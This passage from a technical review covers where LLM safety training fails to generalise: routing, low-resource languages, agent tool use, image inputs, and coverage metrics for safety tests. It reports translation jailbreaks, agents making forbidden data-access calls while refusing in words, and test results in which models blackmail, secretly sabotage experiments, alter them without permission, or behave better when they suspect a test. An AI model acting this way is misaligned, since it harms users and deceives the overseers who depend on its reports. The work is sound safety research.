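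Keeping harmful requests on their original routes still helped in both kinds of model. With Kim and colleagues' method, the share of unsafe answers after harmful fine-tuning fell from 67% to 4% in Qwen3, and from 78% to 8% in Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model from the same family as the one Siddiky studied. The largest model in these experiments had 141 billion parameters, and Liang and colleagues did not test RASA on any model larger than Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion. It is therefore unknown how much the largest current MoE models depend on routing for safety.

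## Languages, tool use and image inputs that safety training rarely covers

Researchers can also test how far safety training generalises by giving a model inputs that its safety data rarely includes, such as requests in less common languages, tasks that involve software tools, and unfamiliar images. Models often refuse less reliably on these inputs, for several possible reasons. A model may detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway, because it learned to refuse only in other settings. It may fail to detect the harm, as in the models that Jain and colleagues found to represent harmful requests as safe ones. Or it may lack the ability to handle the language or task, and so neither refuse nor give much real help.

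The remedy depends on why the model behaves unsafely. If safety training did not generalise to some inputs, more varied safety examples can correct this, but a model that barely understands Swahili may first need more Swahili in pretraining. Behaviour alone rarely identifies the cause and cannot show which weights are responsible for it. The most informative experiments therefore change only one thing at a time, such as the language or the instructions.

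### Languages

#### How large the gap is

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of safety in low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text. Its most striking figures come from older models such as GPT-4. Harmful English requests got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

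The gap now varies widely between models and sometimes runs the other way. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, removed the harmful phrases from 200 English requests and had a language model translate the remaining templates. They filled the blanks with either generic harmful terms or details from the local culture. Filling the same blanks with harmless terms gave them a test of over-refusal. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over up to 60 languages:

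| Model | Original English | Translated | With local details | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

A developer who tested Olmo only on the English requests would have found no unsafe answers. Llama was safer in other languages than in English, perhaps because its answers in those languages are less competent and so less harmful. Qwen3.5 has almost no gap between English and other languages, so a large gap is not inevitable. GPT-OSS is about as safe as Qwen3.5, but it declined almost a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, because fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless"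 labels. The comparison with English is also imperfect, because the translated requests also contain new terms.

Models can also have gaps that an average doesn't show. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed, generic and local terms produced unsafe answers about equally often. But of the harmful behaviours that produced an unsafe answer with at least one kind of term, only 40% to 45% did so with both.

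They then trained several models on refusals and harmless answers from their dataset, which has training data in 44 languages. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9% in Olmo 3 7B and from 15.9% to 2.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Languages missing from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it. This is good evidence that refusal can transfer between languages, although with so many in the training data, some of the missing ones were probably closely related to one of them. However, Olmo's over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and Llama's score in school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

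#### What English safety data does in other languages

Training on English alone gives a cleaner test of reach. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tuned two models on 2,000 English safety examples and measured their unsafe answers in five languages:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
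| English | 10.2% | 0.6% | 21.9% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 37.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 33.4% | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The English examples made Llama much safer in every language. In Qwen3, they nearly eliminated unsafe answers in English but made almost no difference in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili. This may be because a correction spreads between two languages only to the extent that they share internal directions, and Llama's languages share more of them. Shin and Hwang did not compare the two models' representations, so this is a guess. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a dataset in 12 European languages, found that English-only refusal training can transfer unevenly even among European languages.

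The rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the judge. The AI judge used for the table rated 55.9% of Llama's original Swahili answers unsafe, while a second judge rated 14.7% unsafe. By both judges' ratings, English training helped Llama in Swahili but did not help Qwen3, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the rates. Some of the disagreement may come from confused or incoherent answers, which would be failures of ability rather than safety.

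#### Copying layers from an English safety model

Developers often adapt a model to a new language by training it on ordinary instructions, which can make it less safe. After such training in Korean, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 37.8% to 57.9%. Shin and Hwang tried to repair the adapted models by combining them with the English safety model. For each layer, they calculated what share of the total weight changes from language training occurred there, and did the same for safety training. If one share was clearly larger, they used the layer from the corresponding model. Otherwise, they averaged the two models' layers.

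In Llama, this lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 57.9% to 12.8% in Korean and from 50.0% to 31.2% in Bengali, but only from 58.5% to 48.8% in Swahili. In Qwen3, it had no effect on the Swahili rate. On average, 31.4% of the combined Llama models' answers were unsafe, compared with 24.2% for the English safety model alone. So in Llama, copying layers mostly restored protection that the language training would otherwise have removed, and did not extend refusal further than English data already had.

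#### Editing weights to match English

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) tries to extend refusal to other languages by editing weights directly. It looks for safety neurons, meaning MLP neurons whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless requests. High-resource languages shared more of these neurons with each other than low-resource languages did. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in other languages too, but by amounts that varied widely between languages.

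They therefore changed the weights so that a harmful request in another language would activate these neurons as its English version does. For a single neuron, their method chooses a change $\delta$ to the key that minimises

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}}(\delta\cdot x-d_x)^2+\gamma\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}}(\delta\cdot x)^2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $d_x$ is the gap between the neuron's target activation, taken from English, and its current input. The first term closes this gap, the second preserves the neuron's response to harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. The full method solves for all the safety neurons in a layer at once and limits the rank of the change. A formula gives the solution, so the method needs no gradient training.

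Suppose a harmful request gives the vector $(0,1)$, a harmless one gives $(0.6,0.8)$, and the gap is 0.8. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the best change is about $(-1.07,0.8)$. It adds 0.8 for the harmful request and nothing for the harmless one, because $-0.64+0.64=0$. But if the model represented both requests by the same vector, any change would affect both equally, and with $\gamma=1$ the best compromise would add 0.4 to each. The method can therefore extend refusal to a new kind of harmful request only if the model already represents it differently from harmless ones.

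Liang, Wang and Wang tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests in each language. They also tried *MPO* (2025), a training method that uses a model's preference for safe answers in its dominant language to guide the others. The table gives the number of unsafe answers:

| Model | Language | Before | Weight editing | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
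| | Japanese | 79 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| | Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| | Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| | Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| | Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| | Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

Weight editing removed more than half of the unsafe answers in Japanese but only about 40% in Bengali, where the problem was worst. It made both Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. MPO did much better than weight editing for Qwen2.5 in Bengali, so the edit had not reached the limit of what the model could learn. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed in these two models, but those tests would not reveal over-refusal.

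### Tool use

#### Refusing in words after acting

A model can refuse to describe a harmful action and still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early case in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that people had reworded, although it refused the same requests in chat.

They tested six newer models in February 2026 with simulated tools for work in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer operations. The models received requests for data they should not access, such as patients' records. Some requests were disguised and others were plain. Each run had two scores: whether the model tried to make a forbidden tool call, and whether its final message refused without revealing private data. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the model refused in text but had also made a forbidden call:

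| Model | No forbidden call, ordinary instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refusal with a forbidden call, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |

The six models produced 219 such contradictions under the safety instructions, in about 5% of the runs. Every model produced some, and nearly half were in the legal tasks. Models more often made a forbidden call without refusing, so the contradictions are only a small part of the problem.

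Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the action as simultaneous, but they scored only the message that came after all the tool calls. A model could have opened a file, seen private records in it and then declined to pass them on. This explanation fits the fact that 167 of the 219 cases involved only one forbidden call. The call was still a failure, because the tools' descriptions warned that the data was sensitive, but it was less serious than a refusal that hides a continuing action.

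The differences between models are also hard to interpret. With ordinary instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, only 11% to 24% were safe, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. However, a model that refuses immediately makes no tool calls, so excluding runs without calls also excludes the clearest refusals.

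Other results suggest that many of these failures happened because the models' safety training didn't extend to tool use. Adding three sentences of safety instructions made every model safer, so the models could avoid many forbidden calls but didn't do so by default. In 222 of Claude's 254 failed runs, an automated keyword search found signs that the model had noticed the risk before acting, though this count is rough because the search's error rate is unknown. In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulation, decided to rely on the system's own access controls, and then tried to read four secret credentials.

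#### Legitimate requests that need caution

Refusal is often the wrong response for an agent. An agent asked to free up disk space, for example, should delete some files but not important ones. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied mostly requests of this kind, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. An AI judge scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

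All 19 open models scored poorly on safety, between 1.2 and 1.8 according to one judge. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family scored between 2.2 and 2.6. In one task, a user asked to increase the dose of a patient's medicine without saying by how much, and Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the record. Developers had already given safety training to all four models that Plaut chose for further training, but it evidently had not taught them this sort of caution.

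They could learn it, though. Plaut used DPO with low-rank adaptation on half of the tasks and tested the models on the other half. The trained Qwen model asked the user for the missing dose. Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful, expecting this to undo the gains. To measure what survived, let $S$ stand for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for safety training followed by helpfulness training:

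$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety}(S,H)-\text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S)-\text{safety}(H)}$$

A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the whole gain, and 1 means that it erased none of it. For example, if the scores are 1.5 after $H$, 2.5 after $S$ and 2.34 after both, the persistence is 0.84. The measured average was also 0.84, and individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. By contrast, almost none of the gains in helpfulness survived later safety training.

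This result is more encouraging than what Qi and colleagues found in chat, where even harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's refusals. Plaut suggests this may be because cautious behaviour in these tasks is also nearly the most helpful behaviour, so later training does little to change it. But Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak. The study used one method, one set of tasks and models with at most 14 billion parameters. Its training and test tasks came from the same collection, so it shows that safety can last through further training, but not that it extends to new kinds of input.

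With every training method, safer models tended to be less helpful. The models did not learn to gather information before acting, even though some examples in the data showed this behaviour and scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

#### Safety learned from chat

Kutasov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that chat training can generalise to tool use. They found that the content of the examples mattered more than their resemblance to the test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests in which an agent could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

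The chats in which Claude advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked just as well with about 1/28 as much data. Most of the benefit depended on a final step that revised each response to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, even though the topic and format of the chats stayed the same.

A simpler change also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to the chats used in reinforcement learning and varied the instructions at the start of the chats, and misbehaviour in the agent tests fell substantially. The model did not need the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same. In the first section's invented example, a refusal depended partly on whether a request arrived as a chat message. Adding tool descriptions would make that a less reliable signal during training,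 so the model would have to base its refusals more on the harm a request could do.

Training can also tie good behaviour to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model's expectations of other AIs probably came from science fiction. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although this material did not resemble the tests. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The safety examples alone therefore don't determine how a model will generalise.

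Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

#### How often recent models misbehave

Recent models rarely commit some of the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, even in scenarios designed to provoke it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a simulated AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Ten models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one.

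Twenty runs without sabotage are limited evidence about any one model, since the 95% confidence interval for its sabotage rate still extends to about 16%. Many of the ten models also blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and GPT-5.4 in 5. On the other hand, Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work.

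Low rates of misbehaviour may also be misleading if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. According to a talk published by FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. But suspecting a test does not always improve behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8.

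Another scenario shows why it is hard to infer the cause of a failure from a single run. GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors about a payment to himself. In a different run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. Both runs used the same weights, so safety training had not left out the ability to recognise the harm and refuse altogether, but the model did not use that ability reliably.

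### Image inputs

Models that accept images usually combine a language model with an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. A small projection network then converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that normally takes its image vectors from the second-to-last layer of a 24-layer encoder. When the researchers took the vectors from other layers, the model gave more harmful answers to harmful written requests, even when the pictures were harmless.

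Only the image vectors differed between the two cases; the language model's weights and the written request were the same. This fits the account in which a correction applies only to inputs that overlap with those used in training. Users do not normally choose the encoder layer, so this is a test of the network's internals rather than of ordinary use, but it could matter to a developer who skips layers to save computation.

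#### Training with other layers

The remedy is to include the other layers in safety training. Bachu and colleagues adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Their version, layer-wise PPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\!\left(-K\hat A,\;-\mathrm{clip}(K,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right],\qquad K=\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid P(e_l),e_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid P(e_l),e_T)}$$

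- $e_l$ is the set of image vectors from encoder layer $l$, $P$ is the projection network and $e_T$ represents the written request.
- $K$ compares the probability of the response $y$ under the current language model with its probability before the latest update.
- $\hat A$, the advantage, measures how much better the response scored than expected. The score comes from a reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original language model.
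- The clip function keeps $K$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which removes the incentive for large updates.

For example, suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a refusal has an advantage of 1. The loss falls from $-1$ to $-1.2$ as the refusal becomes 20% more likely, and then stops falling until the next round. The only difference from ordinary PPO is that $e_l$ replaces the vectors from the usual layer. The encoder and the projection network stay frozen, so training updates only the language model.

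Bachu and colleagues measured harmful answers before and after this training on three sets of requests:

| Test requests | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests from the training collection | 53.8% → 18.4% | 49.3% → 9.6% | 48.6% → 3.5% |
| A small set made for the study | 75.4% → 45.2% | 70.0% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 21.3% |
| AdvBench requests with everyday photographs | 83.3% → 67.9% | 53.5% → 37.8% | 51.2% → 21.6% |

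The training helped in every case, but much more on requests from the collection used in training. Covering more layers therefore did not remove the need for varied requests. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures, averaged over all layers, hardly changed, falling from 48.7% to 48.2% after training.

With image vectors from early layers, the model may fail partly because it cannot interpret the image well, and not only because safety training did not cover those layers. The original model answered 24.8% of ordinary picture questions correctly with vectors from layers 1 to 8, compared with 74.1% for layers 17 to 24. In the published examples, after training, the model explicitly refused harmful requests when the vectors came from layers 15 and 19, but replied that it was not sure what the user was asking when they came from layers 9 and 13. Both kinds of reply count as safe, but the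 second does not show that the model recognised the harm.

Bachu and colleagues adapt theory from PPO that supports improvement only for the layer used in training, and they acknowledge that gaps remain. Their alignment experiments also used only harmless pictures, so the results do not show whether the model would refuse a request whose harmful part is in the image.

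## How to measure how much of a network safety training and tests reach

Researchers found the gaps described in the previous section by choosing a kind of input, such as a rare language, and testing it. A developer could also record which parts of the network a set of inputs uses, then look for the parts it misses. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

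Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests runs. Statement coverage counts individual instructions, and branch coverage counts the alternatives at each decision. If a faulty instruction runs only when the input is one particular number, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but statement coverage below 100% will show engineers that some code hasn't been run. A European standard for space software requires 100% statement coverage at two of its critical levels, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues note in *DeepGauge* (2018).

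Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the code is mostly matrix multiplication and runs in full for every input. What the network has learned is in its weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input could run all the code of most of the networks they tested while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore counted neurons instead of instructions. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $a_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, neuron coverage is

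$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N: a_n(x)>t\ \text{for at least one}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues added several stricter versions. One of them, top-$k$ neuron coverage, counts a neuron only if it is among the $k$ most active in its layer for at least one input:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{i}\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

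Here $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$. The following invented network has two layers of four neurons, and the table gives their activations on three test inputs:

| Layer | Neuron | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
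| 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, input A activates neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6, so its neuron coverage is 4/8, or 50%. Input B adds neuron 7 and input C adds neuron 3, which brings the total to 6/8, or 75%. None of the inputs activates neuron 4 or 8, so these tests cannot reveal a fault in what those neurons contribute.

Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers the coverage to 50%, because neurons 3 and 7 no longer count. Top-1 coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%, because neuron 1 is the most active in the first layer on all three inputs, and in the second layer neuron 5 is the most active on A and B and neuron 6 on C. The same three tests therefore cover 75%, 50% or 37.5% of the network, depending on the definition.

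#### Early results with images

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues measured top-1 coverage with 5,000 ordinary photographs and found 58.8% in one image classifier and 26.8% in another. Coverage rose when they added altered photographs that the classifiers got wrong, and they took this as a sign that higher coverage helps to find faults. But the enlarged sets contained twice as many images, which alone could raise coverage.

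They also counted distinct patterns of top neurons across all the layers. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns in each classifier, so this count mostly reflected the number of photographs.

Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage may not expose many errors on its own, and they combined it with a search for inputs on which similar networks disagreed. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak relationship between coverage and robustness. Researchers have since proposed many other coverage criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys versions that count combinations of neurons, clusters of activations, and paths through several layers.

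### Why these measures suit language models badly

Some of the criteria take too much computation to use on a large language model. One divides each neuron's normal activation range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. To find the normal range, the tester has to run the network on its training data, which for a model like Olmo 3 means trillions of tokens. Another compares every pair of neurons in a layer. Even in GPT-2 medium, the MLP neurons form about 200 million such pairs.

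Plain neuron coverage takes little compute to measure, but it is usually so close to its maximum that more tests can barely raise it. A language model processes every token of a prompt, so each neuron has many chances to activate. In the experiments on RACC, described below, a basic set of harmful prompts already activated about 99% or more of the neurons in three 7-billion-parameter models.

The more serious problem is that neurons respond to any change of wording. Most of them presumably help with grammar, topic and style, so adding a recipe or a poem to a set of harmful requests can activate more neurons and raise coverage without testing the model's safety any further.

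### RACC: coverage of safety-related directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to avoid both problems by measuring coverage along a small number of internal directions related to harm. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a calibration set of about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the kinds of harm to be tested.
2. Run the model on these prompts and record its hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers. The researchers used layers 15 to 18 of 32.
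3. Find the principal components of the hidden states. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. RACC keeps the first 64.
4. Run the model on each test prompt and compute its score on each direction.
5. Use the scores to calculate six coverage criteria, and average the results over the layers.

The score of prompt $x$ on direction $v_j$ is its projection,

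$$f_j(x)=v_j\cdot\big(h(x)-\mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state and $\mu$ is the average hidden state of the calibration set. Suppose that $\mu=(1,1)$ and that the two directions are $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$. A prompt with the hidden state $(6,6)$ differs from the average by $(5,5)$, so it scores $3+4=7$ on the first direction and $4-3=1$ on the second. With a threshold of 5, which is RACC's default for single directions, this prompt covers the first direction only.

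The first three criteria in the table are shares of all possible single directions, and the other three are shares of all possible combinations.

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which at least one prompt scores above the threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Score ranges (ten per direction) that contain at least one prompt |
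| Semantic cluster coverage | Groups of similar calibration prompts (32 in all) that are the closest group to at least one test prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which the same prompt scores above a lower threshold |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Groups that are the closest to some test prompt but still far from it |

Some directions are easy to interpret. In Vicuna 7B, the highest-scoring prompts on one direction concerned deception, and other directions corresponded to workplace harassment, weapons and self-harm. But the calibration set contains no harmless prompts, so the principal components describe how harmful prompts differ from each other, which may include differences in topic or wording unrelated to harm. For example, the prompt that covered the most pairs was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above the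 threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs.

#### Duplicated, harmless and high-quality prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues started with a basic set of harmful prompts and added one of four kinds of prompt: new harmful prompts, paraphrases of existing ones, harmless prompts, or high-quality prompts, meaning those that had succeeded in getting a harmful answer. Under a useful criterion, coverage should rise most for the high-quality prompts and hardly at all for the paraphrases and harmless prompts. The table compares the average change in coverage under RACC's six criteria with the average under five neuron-level criteria, across three models and using prompts from two public test sets.

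| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| High-quality prompts | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron coverage the most, so a tester who tried to maximise it would fill the test set with irrelevant prompts. They raised RACC coverage only slightly. RACC was less successful at filtering out paraphrases, which raised its coverage on OR-Bench by more than half as much as new harmful prompts did.

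In a more practical test, the researchers used each measure to choose half the prompts from a pool in which half were harmless or duplicated. With SORRY-Bench, 70% of the prompts chosen by RACC were useful, compared with 25% of those chosen by neuron coverage. Neuron coverage therefore did worse than choosing at random, which would give about 50%.

RACC also increased with the variety of harms. When the researchers kept the number of prompts at 100 but increased the number of harm categories from two to ten, RACC's average rose by 52%, while the neuron-level average rose by 1%.

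The evidence that high-quality prompts raise RACC coverage more than ordinary harmful ones is much weaker. Wei, Zhang and colleagues report that this held consistently when they varied the settings of all six criteria in Vicuna 7B, but in their results tables the high-quality prompts raised coverage less in 39 of 48 comparisons. RACC therefore seems useful for removing irrelevant prompts from a test set, but it may not identify the prompts most likely to expose a failure.

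### Whether higher neuron coverage reveals more errors

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated neuron coverage in language models more broadly. It tested seven coverage criteria on models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The tasks were ordinary, such as classifying news, translating and summarising, so the results do not directly concern refusal.

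Ren and colleagues left out top-$k$ coverage because of the computation it requires. They included criteria based on each neuron's normal range, although Wei, Zhang and colleagues had ruled these criteria out as impractical. Ren and colleagues could measure the ranges because they fine-tuned their models on fairly small datasets. A developer of a general chat model would have to use far more text.

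#### Errors and harmless changes

The main experiment corrected the weakness in the early work on images. Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. They added to the original set either changed texts that the model now got wrong or an equal number that it still got right. If a criterion detects errors, it should rise more when the added texts are ones the model got wrong.

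Ren and colleagues found that errors increased coverage by an average of only 0.32% more than harmless changes did. One coverage measure counts neurons that go outside their normal range. In models of the same type as GPT-2 and Llama, coverage by this measure rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and by 21.6 with the harmless changes. Nearly all of the increase came from adding unfamiliar text.

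#### Variety and the search for new tests

Coverage was a better measure of variety. The researchers compared varied texts with sets made of near-copies of a small sample, and the criteria ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on generation tasks. The criteria also correctly ranked sets by how evenly the sets covered a task's categories in 30 of 33 comparisons.

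This last result seems to conflict with RACC's, where neuron coverage barely changed with the number of harm categories. The difference may come from training. Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned each model to separate the categories in their experiment, which would make different neurons more likely to respond to each one. The chat models in the RACC experiments had not been trained to separate the harm categories.

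Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide an automated search for errors, in which the software continues to alter any text that activates something new in the network. Random changes caused errors in 1,589 of 10,000 cases. Guiding the search with a single coverage criterion raised this to between 1,604 and 1,815, and combining three criteria raised it to 2,045. Coverage can therefore make a search somewhat more efficient, even though a high coverage score is poor evidence that a test set is good at finding errors.

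Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. This may have made the criteria less sensitive, because a neuron that responds strongly to a single word might appear inactive. A refusal can depend on just a few tokens, so a safety test would probably need to record activations at the most important positions separately.

### An audit of exposure in training and in use

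All of these criteria count a neuron or direction as covered after a single use. This standard is low for testing and even less adequate for training, because a few examples may not be enough to correct an expert. A developer could instead compare how often the model uses each part during safety training with how often it uses that part in ordinary use.

The following figures are invented. They describe one layer of a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts. The router sends each token to one expert.

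| Expert | Share of safety-training tokens | Share of tokens in use | Training share ÷ use share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 18% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 18% | 15% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 8% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 8% | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 15% | 0.007 |

Safety training uses every expert at least once, so its coverage is 100% by the usual definition. But expert 8 processes 15% of tokens in deployment and only 0.1% in safety training. If the safety data contains 10 million tokens, expert 8 processes 10,000, while expert 1 processes 3 million. Safety training also rarely uses expert 7, but this is less urgent because the model rarely uses that expert in deployment either.

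If $s_i$ is expert $i$'s share of safety training and $u_i$ its share of use, the total gap is

$$G=\sum_i\max(0,\;u_i-s_i)$$

For this layer, $G$ is $2+2.1+1+14.9=20$ percentage points, and expert 8 accounts for about three-quarters of it. A gap of zero would mean the model uses its experts in the same proportions in both settings.

The developer would next find out which inputs use expert 8. If most of them are tool calls, it would make sense to add safety examples with tools to both the training data and the tests. If the tests contain only the same kind of chat prompts as the training data, they will rarely use expert 8 either, so a high score would be little evidence about how safe it is.

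Simple token counts can overstate how much training an expert has received, because late tokens in a refusal produce very small gradients. The developer should therefore weight each token by the size of its gradient. The router also changes during training, so recording its choices at the time is better than reconstructing them afterwards from the finished model.

The same comparison is possible in a dense model, using internal directions instead of experts. A correction affects only inputs that overlap with the training inputs, so the developer could measure the inputs' average squared projection on each direction, once for the safety data and once for ordinary use, and look for directions where it is large in use but small in training. For an open model such as Olmo 3, outside researchers could measure the safety data themselves, but they would need usage records from a company that runs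 the model to measure ordinary use.

### From a coverage gap to its cause

An exposure gap shows a developer which parts of the model to check, but the model may still behave safely when it uses them. Attention and other shared parts might stop expert 8 from receiving a harmful request in a form that would trigger a harmful response. High exposure doesn't guarantee safety either. Safety training probably reached nearly all of Mixtral's experts, but its refusals still depended heavily on routing.

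A method calibrated on known harms can also miss unknown ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and tested it on prompts from two others. Average coverage was about 25% lower for these prompts than for prompts from the original categories. They reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures what it was calibrated to measure. But prompts about a new kind of harm would also get a low score, so a tester who relied on RACC might discard them.

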